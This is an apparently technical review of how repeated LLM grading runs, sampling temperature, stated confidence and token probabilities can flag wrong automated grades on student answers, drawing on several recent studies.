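Grades on which the runs disagreed were far more likely to be wrong than unanimous grades. Treating the three rows as three levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.74. However, 19 of the 33 wrong grades were not flagged for review at the 0.4 threshold.

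Eight of the wrong grades went unflagged because four of the five runs agreed, which the threshold allows. An instructor who reviewed every answer with any disagreement would catch these too, but would have to read 68 answers instead of 39. Chen and Wan doubted that the extra reading was worthwhile. On these figures it seems reasonable, since grades with a four-to-one split were wrong almost as often as the more divided ones.

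The other 11 were unanimous, so no threshold on the spread of these runs could have flagged them. Some might have varied if GPT-4o had graded them more times. Others were probably consistent errors, which the prompt can cause. On the problem about a ball launched by a spring, the rubric explanation stressed one formula for the ball's height, and GPT-4o looked for its symbols. Some students had described the same height in words or measured it from a different starting point. Every run uses the same prompt, so a misleading instruction can skew all five grades in the same direction.

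Chen and Wan rewrote the explanation in the rubric to cover these cases, and wrong grades on that problem fell by 9, from 16 to 7. Reviewing the high-entropy answers under the old prompt would have caught only 5 of the 16.

Chen and Wan also revised the prompt for the third problem, which was about colliding boulders. Across the two problems, wrong grades fell from 36 to 20. Wrong grades with some disagreement between runs fell from 29 to 13, while unanimous wrong grades stayed at seven. The better prompts therefore mostly removed errors that spread could already have detected. The numbers are small, and they tested the new prompts on the same answers they had studied when writing them, so the improvement might be smaller on new answers.

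### What counts as wrong in the physics study

Counting a grade as wrong only if it differs from both human graders' grades keeps one grader's mistake from being counted as the model's, but it also misses some of the model's errors. When the two humans disagree, a model grade that matches either one counts as correct. The published agreement rates imply that the model matched exactly one grader on 60 of the 256 answers. Some of those answers may be ambiguous, and on others the model may have matched the grader who was mistaken.

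The standard also affects how useful the spread looks. Of the 39 answers with the most disagreement, 25 count as false alarms, but some may be ambiguous answers that an instructor would want to read. Chen and Wan do not report how many of the 25 the human graders also disagreed on. Their standard also treats an error on one rubric item the same as errors on all three.

Runs differed on 22 of the 33 wrong grades, so the SD of total points could have flagged at most those 22. It would have flagged fewer if the differing item grades added up to the same total.

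Chen and Wan compared the share of wrong grades their index caught, about 40%, with Liu and colleagues' accuracy of 0.69, which is a different measure, and concluded that their own index was less accurate. Calculated the same way as the 0.69, the accuracy of their index at the 0.4 threshold is 0.83, while accepting every grade would have scored 0.87. When most grades are right, a teacher can get a high accuracy by reviewing nothing, so this measure is a poor way to judge a confidence signal. The share of wrong grades caught is more informative. Chen and Wan's index caught 42% and Liu and colleagues' caught about 30%, with similar shares of answers under review. This comparison is still rough, because Liu and colleagues used a single set of human grades as the standard.

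### Large errors in computer science answers

Dadu, Singh and Banerjee (2025) ran a much larger test of the SD in *Grade Guard*, a system for grading short answers. They used the Mohler dataset, which contains answers from an introductory computer science course. Two people had marked each answer from 0 to 5, and the average of their marks, rounded to the nearest half point, served as the correct grade. Four models graded each answer ten times.

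The system first chooses a temperature for each model based on the root mean square error (RMSE) for a sample of answers spread across the range of marks. RMSE is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's grade and the human one. The system then sets an SD threshold that balances the error of the accepted grades against the number of answers sent to humans. Finally, the model scores every answer in the dataset ten times. The system accepts the mean of the ten scores if their SD is within the threshold and otherwise sends the answer to a human.

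Dadu and colleagues report that Grade Guard lowered the RMSE by 19% for Upstage's Solar Pro, 24% for Upstage's Solar Mini, 4% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 10% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. These figures combine the effects of changing the temperature, averaging ten runs and escalating some answers to a human. For Solar Pro, the RMSE was 1.20 points at the default temperature, 1.08 at the chosen temperature and 0.97 with the full system, so about half of the improvement came before any escalation.

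The published error counts allow escalation to be examined separately. The table shows how many grades were off by more than one point and how many of those the SD flagged. Dadu and colleagues divide the SD by ten before applying the threshold, so the table converts their thresholds back to points.

| Model | Temperature | SD threshold in points | Answers escalated, of 2,420 | Errors above one point | Of these, escalated |
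|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Pro | 0.1 | 0.3 | 335 (14%) | 478 | 164 (34%) |
| Solar Mini | 1.1 | 0.4 | 979 (40%) | 602 | 384 (64%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4 (0.2%) | 755 | 2 (0.3%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.2 | 0.8 | 21 (0.9%) | 803 | 15 (2%) |

For the two Solar models, a large SD was a useful sign that a grade was wrong. Among Solar Pro's escalated grades, 49% were off by more than one point, compared with 15% of its accepted grades. For Solar Mini, the figures were 39% and 15%. Solar Pro's escalated grades also matched the human mark exactly less often (11%) than its accepted grades (56%).

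For Gemini and GPT-4o mini, the system accepted nearly everything, including almost all of the large errors. A third of GPT-4o mini's grades (803) were off by more than one point, and the system escalated only 15 of them. The high thresholds explain part of this, since lower ones would have escalated more answers, but the published counts don't show how many of the large errors had an SD close to zero. The temperature of 0.2 may also have mattered, because it leaves a model's scores little room to vary. Dadu and colleagues chose it for accurate grades rather than an informative SD.

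Two features of the design may make the results look better than they should. Dadu and colleagues set the temperatures and thresholds on a sample from the same dataset as the final test. They also did not compare answers that had similar mean scores, so some of the SD's apparent success may come from picking out middling answers.

### Checking a score against the student's other work

In all three studies, some wrong grades varied little across repeated scores. To find them, a teacher needs information from outside those scores. In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) used information from the rest of the exam.

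The study used data from 252 students who sat a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. GPT-4o transcribed the handwritten pages, and GPT-4-Turbo graded each part ten times, awarding between 0% and 100% of the credit for each rubric item. The study compared these grades with those of the teaching assistants, who nearly always gave full credit or none.

Kortemeyer and Nöhl compared the model's score for each rubric item with a prediction from item response theory, a statistical method for analysing tests. The method assumes that every student has an ability, θ, and every item a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a, which is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The probability that a student earns the credit is

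p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A computer program estimates all of these values together from the whole table of scores. The uncertainty of a grade is then the gap between the predicted credit, p, and the credit that the model gave, s:

u = |p − s|

Suppose a student's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty and the item's discrimination is 2, so the predicted credit is 0.88. If the model gives 0.2 in all ten runs, the SD is zero, and a teacher who relied on the SD would accept the grade. But the gap between the predicted credit and the model's score is 0.68, so a teacher who reviews every grade with a gap of 0.5 or more would look at the answer. The method can therefore flag a score that is stable but unusual for the student, which can't be detected from spread alone.

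Comparing assigned credit with predicted credit can flag a strong student's real mistake and miss a weak student who wrongly loses credit. Because the predictions come from the model's own scores, the comparison can also miss an error that affects every student. GPT-4-Turbo at first gave no student credit for an item about the pressure inside a freeze-dryer. This made the item look extremely difficult, so the predicted credit and the gap were both close to zero. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found the problem because the item stood apart in a plot of correlations between items.

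They tested the filter by comparing the points that the model and the assistants gave each student on the accepted items. They used R², the share of the variation in one set of points explained by a straight-line fit to the other. With a limit of 0.5 on the gap, the filter accepted 80% of the grades and R² was 0.72. They then added a rule that a human must check every item to which the model gave little or no credit. This raised R² to 0.91 and reduced the share of accepted grades to 50%. Stricter settings raised R² to 0.96 but left only 21% of the grades to the model.

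The increase from 0.72 to 0.91 came from the added rule, not from the comparison with predicted credit. GPT-4-Turbo was usually right when it awarded credit but less reliable when it refused credit, so checking the refusals helped. Changing the limit on the gap made little difference to accuracy over most of its range. R² can also rise without better grading, because students differ in how many of their items pass the filter, and those with more accepted items collect more points from both graders.

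Kortemeyer and Nöhl used the SD of the ten scores only to look for unclear rubric items. The SD was large for most items on a student-drawn diagram, which the model graded from a verbal description. Kortemeyer and Nöhl rewrote those items and others that looked odd in the statistical analysis, then had the model regrade the affected parts, but agreement with the assistants became slightly worse. The statistical analysis also did not flag two items that contained copy-and-paste errors. They suggest that the model may have worked around mistakes in the rubric because the prompt included the text of the problem.

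### Spread across different answers

Chang and Ginter (2024), in *Automatic Short Answer Grading for Finnish with ChatGPT*, found that grading was worse on questions where different students' scores had a smaller SD. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade 2,000 answers from ten university courses, with 20 answers to each of 100 questions. Each model graded an answer only once with a given prompt, at temperature zero, so the study had no repeated scores and its result doesn't contradict the other studies.

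The study measured grading quality with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with human graders and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises large differences more than small ones. For GPT-4 with one example answer per grade in the prompt, the correlation between kappa and the standard deviation of the model's scores was 0.39, so the model tended to grade better on questions where its scores varied more.

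Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave all 20 answers the same score on 14 of the questions, and on 13 of those it gave every answer full marks. Identical scores do not separate good answers from bad ones, so kappa is zero on those questions.

A large SD and a small SD can therefore both be warning signs. A large SD between runs on one answer suggests that its grade is unstable, while a small SD between students on one question suggests that the model may not be distinguishing between their answers. Chang and Ginter propose bringing in a human when the SD between students is small. This could reveal some errors that repeated scoring would miss, since a model that gives every student full marks in every run has an SD of zero on each answer. But a small SD between students doesn't prove that the grades are wrong, because sometimes all the students have done well.

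### Results from newer models

Liu and colleagues, Chen and Wan, Kortemeyer and Nöhl, and Dadu and colleagues all tested models from 2023 and 2024. A later exam study, *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. Its filter resembled Kortemeyer and Nöhl's, combining a threshold for partial credit with the gap between the model's score and a prediction from item response theory. Under strict settings, the accepted grades were as accurate as human ones, but about 70% of the items still went to human graders. The study did not test the SD. In 2026, *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* still listed principled rules for sending low-confidence cases to humans as an open problem.

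Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but spread can flag the remaining mistakes only if the grades vary between runs. Chen and Wan's revised prompts reduced the number of errors but not the number of unanimous errors, which is a small reason for caution. If better models have the same effect, the SD will flag a smaller share of their errors, even though fewer wrong grades reach students overall.

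## Experiments that change the sampling settings

If a model has only two plausible scores for an answer, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the standard deviation (SD) of its scores over many runs is 0.40. The SD falls to 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.03 at 0.2, and rises to 0.47 at 2. If the temperature stays at 1 but top-p is below 0.8, the software discards the score of 3 and the SD is 0.

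A teacher who escalates answers whose scores have an SD above 0.3 would escalate this answer at a temperature of 1 but accept it at 0.5. The threshold therefore needs to be retuned when the temperature changes.

### How temperature and top-p change the spread

Temperature divides every logit by T, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. If the ratio is r at a temperature of 1, it becomes R = r^(1/T) at a temperature of T. For two scores one point apart,

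SD = √R / (1 + R)

In the example, r is 0.8/0.2, or 4. At a temperature of 0.5 the ratio is 4², or 16, and the SD is 4/17. At 0.2 the ratio is 4⁵, or 1,024, and the SD is 32/1,025.

The table adds two more answers. At a temperature of 1, the model is almost equally likely to give either score to one answer and nearly certain to give a particular score to the other. The column headings show these probabilities.

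| Setting | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the size of the SDs but not their order. If the repeated scores for each answer were split between two neighbouring values and the teacher could do unlimited runs, changing the temperature would not affect the AUROC, and only the threshold would need retuning.

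Neither condition holds in practice. When scores are further apart, changing the temperature can change which answer has the larger SD. An answer that gets a 3 with probability 0.99 and a 0 with probability 0.01 has an SD of 0.30 at a temperature of 1, below the 0.50 of the almost evenly divided answer. At a temperature of 2, its SD is 0.86, while the other answer's is still 0.50.

With few runs, a low temperature also makes it harder to tell answers apart by their spread. For the answer whose two possible scores have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20, the chance that five runs disagree at all is 86% at a temperature of 2, 67% at 1, 26% at 0.5 and about 0.5% at 0.2. At 0.2, both this answer and the nearly certain one would almost always have a spread of zero.

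Top-p has a more abrupt effect. A top-p of 0.7 reduces the SD to zero for every answer whose most likely score has a probability of at least 0.7, but doesn't change the SD of an answer split evenly between two scores. A top-p of 0.1 removes nearly all randomness, because the most likely token almost always has a probability above 0.1 and is then the only one kept.

### When an explanation comes before the score

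These figures are exact only when the model writes the score first. If it writes an explanation before the score, temperature affects every token of the explanation, and the effect on the score can reverse.

Suppose an explanation can begin in eleven ways. One has a probability of 0.30 and always leads to a score of 2. The other ten each have a probability of 0.07 and always lead to a 3. At a temperature of 1, 70% of the runs give a 3 and the SD is 0.46. At 0.5, the most likely beginning becomes more probable relative to each of the others, so 65% of the runs give a 2 and the SD is 0.48. At zero, every run gives a 2. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore changes the most common score from 3 to 2 and slightly raises the SD.

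Real explanations have many branching points, so no formula can convert a threshold from one temperature to another. The teacher has to tune the threshold on human-marked answers, using the same sampling settings as the grading.

### Measured effects of temperature

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a study of chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, measured the SD itself in a small experiment. A model judged 30 chatbot responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average SD was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, while the rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended levels of the responses stayed at about 0.88. The judge was not grading students, but the result fits the calculation above, which suggests that a fixed SD threshold would escalate few responses at one temperature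 and many at another.

Average accuracy can be a poor guide to how temperature affects the spread of repeated scores. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports marking by DeepSeek-V3.2, an openly available model, at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. On structured questions, the average error as a fraction of the marks stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 when the model marked without a solution, and between 0.110 and 0.112 when it had one. The paper concludes that temperature is not a meaningful source of variance for such marking, but these figures show only that the average error hardly changes. Scores for single answers can rise and fall between runs without affecting that average.

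When the model received a false solution, its error was between 0.358 and 0.369 at every temperature, so raising the temperature did not correct for the misleading prompt.

*LLM Judges as Raters* compares repeated scores for 125 essays at temperatures of 0.7 and zero, with three runs per grader. It attributes most of the variation between runs to the temperature, so the SD of such a grader's scores depends heavily on that setting.

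### The SURE experiment on sampling and prompts

None of these comparisons tests whether a different setting makes the spread better at finding wrong grades. Korthals and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. Their procedure is called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation).

The answers came from 46 graduate students in an introductory programming course for psychologists. The questions, spread over five assignments, included coding exercises, so only some were short-answer questions in the usual sense. Each answer could earn from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the rubrics listed deductions. Four of the researchers marked the answers independently, although one marked only the first and last assignments. The most common human score counted as correct, and if two scores tied, either counted.

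The researchers used the most common score from a model's 20 runs as the grade and the agreement share as the confidence. If the agreement share was below a threshold, the simulation replaced the grade with the score of a randomly chosen human grader. The first assignment, with 47 questions, served as a training set. The researchers tried 48 combinations of model, settings and prompt on it, using more than two million model calls.

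They tuned a threshold for each combination by maximising the F1 score,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of wrong grades escalated, FP the number of right grades escalated and FN the number of wrong grades accepted. F1 rewards catching errors and penalises needless review. Most of the best thresholds lay between agreement shares of 0.6 and 0.85. With 20 runs, the first escalates an answer when fewer than 12 runs agree and the second when fewer than 17 do, so the best threshold depended a good deal on the configuration. The median was 0.7, which the researchers then used for the other four assignments.

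Three sampling settings were available for gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model: a temperature of 0, a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.1, and a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 1. A regression estimated how each setting changed the log-odds of a correct grade. The percentages below, calculated from the regression's coefficients, are the chances of a correct grade for an average student and question with an unaltered prompt.

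| Setting for gpt-4.1-nano | One run | Modal score of 20 runs | After simulated human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 79.8% | 83.2% | 94.8% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.1 | 79.7% | 83.2% | 94.9% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 1 | 80.0% | 85.5% | 95.8% |

The coefficient for temperature was −0.002, from a comparison of temperatures 0 and 1 at a top-p of 0.1. Sampling is almost deterministic at that top-p, so the first two rows are nearly the same procedure, and the coefficient is weak evidence that temperature has no effect. Only the third row allows the model to sample freely, and there the coefficient for raising top-p was 0.176 (95% interval 0.075 to 0.275).

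Free sampling made the modal score about two percentage points more accurate but did not improve the accuracy of the score from one run. Korthals and colleagues suggest that varied runs cover a wider range of plausible scores, while runs without randomness repeat the score from the single most likely path.

On the log-odds scale, the gain after human review was not clearly larger than the gain in the modal score. The extra coefficient for review under free sampling was 0.035 (interval −0.065 to 0.130). The experiment therefore shows that free sampling improved the vote, but not that the agreement share became better at separating right grades from wrong ones. The figures after review also depend on how many answers humans graded under each tuned threshold, so a setting can look better simply because humans graded more.

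### Changing the prompt instead

In the same experiment, the researchers tried three ways of varying the prompt between the 20 runs. One shuffled the order of the rubric's deductions. Another told the model to grade as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy person, with five runs for each. The last spread the runs over English, German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, using translations that the researchers checked by translating them back.

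The coefficient was 0.067 for shuffling the rubric and −0.003 for using personas, and both intervals included zero. Using several languages lowered the estimated accuracy of a single run from about 80% to 68% for gpt-4.1-nano at a temperature of 0. The modal score lost only about one point, because the vote offset most of the loss in single runs. The languages did less harm to the accuracy of the two other models, gpt-5-nano and the openly available gpt-oss-20b.

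None of these changes made human review noticeably more or less valuable. The researchers consider two strategies effective: free sampling, and pooling the scores of all three models. On the training set, the pooled scores were about as accurate as those of gpt-oss-20b alone, but their agreement shares separated right grades from wrong ones more clearly.

The wording of the rubric could matter more than the sampling settings. Under one rubric, students lost a point if they did not "explicitly" mention division by zero, and in an earlier study GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that one cannot divide by 0. With that rubric, 45% of the grades on the question were wrong, compared with 14% across the automated conditions of the new experiment, which used a revised rubric. The models also changed, so the rewording may not explain the whole improvement, but no sampling setting changed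 the error rate by nearly as much. Differences between questions were also large, with a standard deviation in the regression of 1.25 on the log-odds scale, about seven times the effect of free sampling.

Korthals and colleagues measured agreement rather than the SD. They also tested an index of how concentrated the scores were and the average distance of the scores from the modal score, which is similar to the SD. Both predicted whether a grade was correct, but neither gave a better model than the agreement share alone. All the measures were highly correlated, perhaps because the scale had only five values. The results for sampling settings probably apply to the SD on a scale this coarse, but they might not on a 20-point question.

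### Where the added variation has to fall

The languages made the scores vary more without making review more useful, and a small calculation shows how that can happen. Let the signal be whether the runs disagree at all, and let w be the share of wrong grades with some disagreement and c the share of correct grades with some. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = ½ + (w − c)/2

If 80 of 100 grades are right, and repeated runs disagree on 10% of the right grades and 40% of the wrong ones, the AUROC for detecting wrong grades from disagreement is 0.65. A teacher who reviews every disagreement reads 16 answers and finds 8 of the 20 errors.

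If both shares rise by 20 percentage points, the teacher reads 36 answers and finds 12 errors, but the AUROC is still 0.65. The 20 extra answers contain 4 errors, the same rate as picking answers at random. If the added variation affected only the wrong grades, the teacher would find the same 12 errors by reading 20 answers, and the AUROC would be 0.75.

A translated prompt may change a score because the translation is awkward, and this can happen to right and wrong scores alike. Raising the temperature has a related limitation, since it can only reveal uncertainty already present in the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives a wrong score to one answer and a right score to another, each with a probability of 0.999 and only one alternative. At a temperature of 2, each score still appears in 97% of runs. Raising the temperature helps when the model's wrong scores tend to have lower probabilities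 than its right ones.

Changing the temperature can make little difference to the scores from the latest models in these experiments. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 900 written conversations in which high-school students explained their answers to mathematics questions. Three people judged whether each conversation met two or three criteria, for 2,100 judgments in all, and the majority judgment served as the standard. The models made each judgment up to seven times at a temperature of 1.

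The table gives agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect. The models' agreement with themselves is for seven runs.

| Model | With humans, one run at temperature 0 | With humans, one run at temperature 1 | With humans, majority of seven at temperature 1 | With itself at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 | 0.903 |
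| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 | 0.966 |

GPT-5.4's grades agreed with each other across runs far more than they agreed with the human grades. If half of all judgments were passes, its figures would mean that two runs differed on about 3% of the judgments, while the majority grade differed from the human one on about 14%. Even at a temperature of 1, many of its wrong grades must have been the same in nearly every run. Because the judgments were yes-or-no, the SD for those wrong grades must also have been low.

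The two smaller models became clearly more accurate at a temperature of 1, even with a single run. In the SURE experiment, by contrast, free sampling did not change the accuracy of single runs. One possible reason is that, as in the example of eleven explanations, the most likely path leads to a different score from most of the others. A teacher who sets the temperature to 0 for consistency may get less accurate grades as well as an uninformative spread.

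### How the best measure depends on the model and the prompt

Li and colleagues' benchmark leaves out the SD, but it covered far more models and subjects than the SURE experiment. The researchers took 60 to 150 answers from each of 14 sets, scored on scales from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4. Two sets were public collections, one of short essays and one of answers to science and other questions. The other twelve came from chemistry and earth-science classes and from adults answering questions about teaching mathematics.

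Li and colleagues tested 14 models, of which seven were commercial, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seven were openly available. Every model scored each answer five times under three kinds of prompt. The first asked for a score with no reasoning, the second asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score, and the third added two example answers for every score level. Li and colleagues call these generation or decoding strategies, but the comparison is between prompts and does not show the effect of temperature.

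The study ranked 14 measures of uncertainty in every combination of model, answer set and prompt, then averaged the ranks. Lower is better, and a measure with no advantage would average about 7.5. The table gives the average ranks for the four measures based on scores and for the best measure based on explanations, which counts how many words the five explanations share. The C-index is similar to AUROC but measures whether larger errors come with greater uncertainty. The ranks in the last two columns are based on how quickly the accepted grades improve as the least certain ones are sent to human graders, first by the share of grades that are correct and then by average error size.

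| Measure | AUROC | C-index | Accuracy of accepted grades | Error of accepted grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 4.71 | 5.44 | 4.91 | 5.50 |
| Agreement share | 4.82 | 5.50 | 5.01 | 5.51 |
| Gap between the two commonest scores | 5.20 | 5.67 | 5.24 | 5.61 |
| Number of distinct scores | 5.86 | 6.55 | 5.75 | 6.32 |
| Shared words in the explanations | 6.97 | 6.69 | 7.03 | 6.78 |

Entropy and the agreement share are so close that the choice between them hardly matters. Ranks don't show how large the differences are or whether the best measure in a given case was any good. The advantage of the score-based measures shrinks in the columns that account for the size of the error, where the SD might have done better than entropy. Li and colleagues found that the score-based measures were strongly correlated with one another. The SD would probably be close to them on such short scales, but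 confirming this would take a direct test.

The ranking of the measures changed least between prompts, more between models and most between answer sets. Li and colleagues looked more closely at the weakest grader, Stable LM 2, and the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, on the two public collections, using the prompt with examples. Measures based on scores worked better for Stable LM 2, but those based on explanations worked better for Gemini 3 Flash. Its explanations were more coherent, so a difference between two of them was more likely to be meaningful.

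They recommend the score-based measures for weak models and the explanation-based ones once a model grades accurately enough. The recommendation is based on only two models, but it agrees with Frohn's results. When a strong model repeats its score in nearly every run, the scores contain little information, but its explanations may still differ.

The researchers also examined how much each measure changed as they increased the number of runs from two to five. The number of distinct scores and the shared-word measure changed least. Entropy values changed more, but they ranked the answers fairly consistently, second only to the shared-word measure. How stable a measure was depended mainly on the model, so enough runs for one model may be too few for its replacement.

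### Why scores can vary at temperature 0

Repeated runs on commercial services often differ even at a temperature of 0, where they should be identical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often a model's verdict flipped between repeated trials. When the temperature was lowered from 1 to 0, the rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's rate was still 50% at a temperature of 0.

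The paper names rounding and the grouping of requests as the likely causes, without testing them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A model's logits come from very long sums. The provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of these additions.

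The resulting differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same logit. The software may then pick one token in the first run and the other in the second, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ. According to the physics study of DeepSeek-V3.2, outputs can also differ because some models send each token to only a few of their many specialised sub-networks, and this routing can vary between runs.

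The variation left at a temperature of 0 is a poor confidence signal unless someone shows otherwise, because it appears only where two tokens are nearly tied. If a model gives a score of 2 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 3 a probability of 0.4, a rounding error will not reverse their order, and the SD is zero even though the model is far from certain. A near tie between two ways of starting a sentence may have nothing to do with the grade but still change the rest of the explanation. The amount of variation also depends on how busy the provider's computers are, so the same answer could fail in the morning and pass in the evening.

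In the SURE experiment, human review helped almost as much at a temperature of 0 as at 1, but seven of the eight prompt conditions at a temperature of 0 changed the prompt between runs, which added variation of its own. The regression included effects for pairs of factors only, so it could not isolate the remaining condition, which used 20 identical prompts. A researcher would need to report that condition's AUROC separately to find out whether the variation that remains at a temperature of 0 is useful.

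### Models with fixed sampling settings

Newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, often have a fixed or restricted temperature. Frohn reports that users can set the temperature of the GPT-5.4 models only with reasoning switched off, and that Google advises against changing it for Gemini 3. Korthals and colleagues could set neither temperature nor top-p for gpt-5-nano, so they varied the length of its responses instead and found no clear effect on accuracy. These restrictions are specific to model versions, so a teacher has to look them up for the version in use.

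Scores can still vary when the settings are fixed, because the model samples its reasoning at settings the provider has chosen. For instance, the scores of the reasoning model o3-mini varied in the study of handwritten college mathematics. But Korthals and colleagues found that the larger GPT-5 gave very consistent scores, whether or not those scores were right.

Turning reasoning off restores control over temperature but can reduce agreement with human judges, by an amount that depends on the model. In Frohn's data, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human judges was 0.701 without reasoning and 0.760 with a little. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.713 at its lowest reasoning level to 0.782 at medium, while GPT-5.4 Mini gained almost nothing. A single GPT-5.4 run with low reasoning cost $3.95 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $16 for five runs without reasoning. A teacher who turned off GPT-5.4's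 reasoning to obtain a spread would therefore pay about four times as much for less accurate grades, and would make up for the lost accuracy only if the spread helped catch enough of the errors.

A provider can also change a hosted model or its default settings, and the user may not notice. *LLM Judges as Raters* recommends having the model rescore a fixed set of essays at regular intervals. In its tests, the average score on a set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of five changes of model version. The same routine could track the average SD, but an SD calculated from a few runs is noisy, so this might require a larger set. If the average SD has changed, the old threshold no longer escalates the same share of answers, and the teacher has to retune it on human-marked work.

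## Comparisons with other confidence signals, and the errors repeated scores miss

Grading an answer five times costs about five times as much as grading it once. Two other confidence signals need only one run: the model's stated confidence, given as a number, and the probability it gave the grade it wrote. Two 2026 studies compared both signals with the agreement share on yes-or-no grades. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement, while Cong and colleagues found the reverse.

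### Confidence from a single run

A teacher gets a stated confidence by asking for it in the prompt, along with the grade. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues asked for a whole number c from 1 to 10 and converted it to (c − 1)/9, so a 10 becomes 1 and an 8 becomes 0.78. Cong and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1. In both cases the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right.

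The token probability comes from the probabilities used to sample the grade token. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues added up the probabilities of all variants of "yes" among the 20 most likely tokens at that position, and did the same for "no". They used the total for the verdict the model had written as its confidence. This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which users of commercial models often lack. Li and colleagues restricted their benchmark to repeated runs partly for this reason.

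When a model writes the score first, at a temperature of 1, repeated scores are draws from the token probabilities, so a teacher with access to those probabilities can calculate the standard deviation (SD) from a single call. For example, if the probabilities of the scores 0 to 3 are 0.05, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.10, the mean is 1.75 and the SD is 0.70. Extra runs would only approximate these values.

When the model writes an explanation before the grade, the token probability measures only how likely the grade is given that explanation. It can therefore be close to 1 in every run even when the grades differ between runs.

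### Stated confidence against agreement on three datasets

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models graded long chemistry explanations from the RiceChem dataset, short science answers from SciEntsBank, and electronics answers averaging about ten words from Beetle. To measure agreement, the researchers had each model grade every answer five times at a temperature between 0.6 and 0.7.

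In the table, the calibration error is the average over all models and datasets, and the AUROC columns are averages over the three datasets. The last column gives the highest coverage, among the six combinations of dataset and model size, at which 90% of the accepted grades were right.

| Signal | Runs per answer | Calibration error | AUROC, small models | AUROC, large models | Highest coverage |
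|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.166 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 31% |
| Agreement share | 5 | 0.229 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.4% |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.235 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 20% |

Agreement took the most compute and was the least reliable signal of which of the large models' grades were right. Its AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.58 on every dataset, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two single-run signals separated right from wrong grades better in large models than in small ones, while agreement was slightly worse in large models. This fits Frohn's finding that GPT-5.4 repeated its judgments in nearly every run, including many of the wrong ones.

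Stated confidence worked better, but still not well. The 31% coverage came from the large models on SciEntsBank. On RiceChem, a teacher could have accepted only 4% of those models' grades at the same accuracy. At a target accuracy of 95%, the highest coverage for any model was 19.5%.

The stated confidences and token probabilities were also mostly high, with 86% above 0.8 and fewer than 1% below 0.2. A teacher who reviewed only the answers with confidence below 0.5 would read very few. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a threshold based on the confidence values that a given model produces.

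### Why most of the wrong grades were unanimous

The five verdicts all agreed in 89.5% of cases, split four to one in 6.1%, and split three to two in 4.5%. The average agreement share was therefore about 97%, but the most common verdict was right only about 74% of the time. This gap of 23 percentage points almost equals the calibration error of 0.229, so nearly all of that error was overconfidence.

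It also explains why the coverage was close to zero. The strictest possible rule, which accepts only unanimous grades, could not have met the 10% error target. Of every 100 grades, about 26 were wrong and about 10.5 were divided. Even if every divided grade had been wrong, about 15.5 of the 89.5 unanimous grades would still have been wrong, an error rate of 17%.

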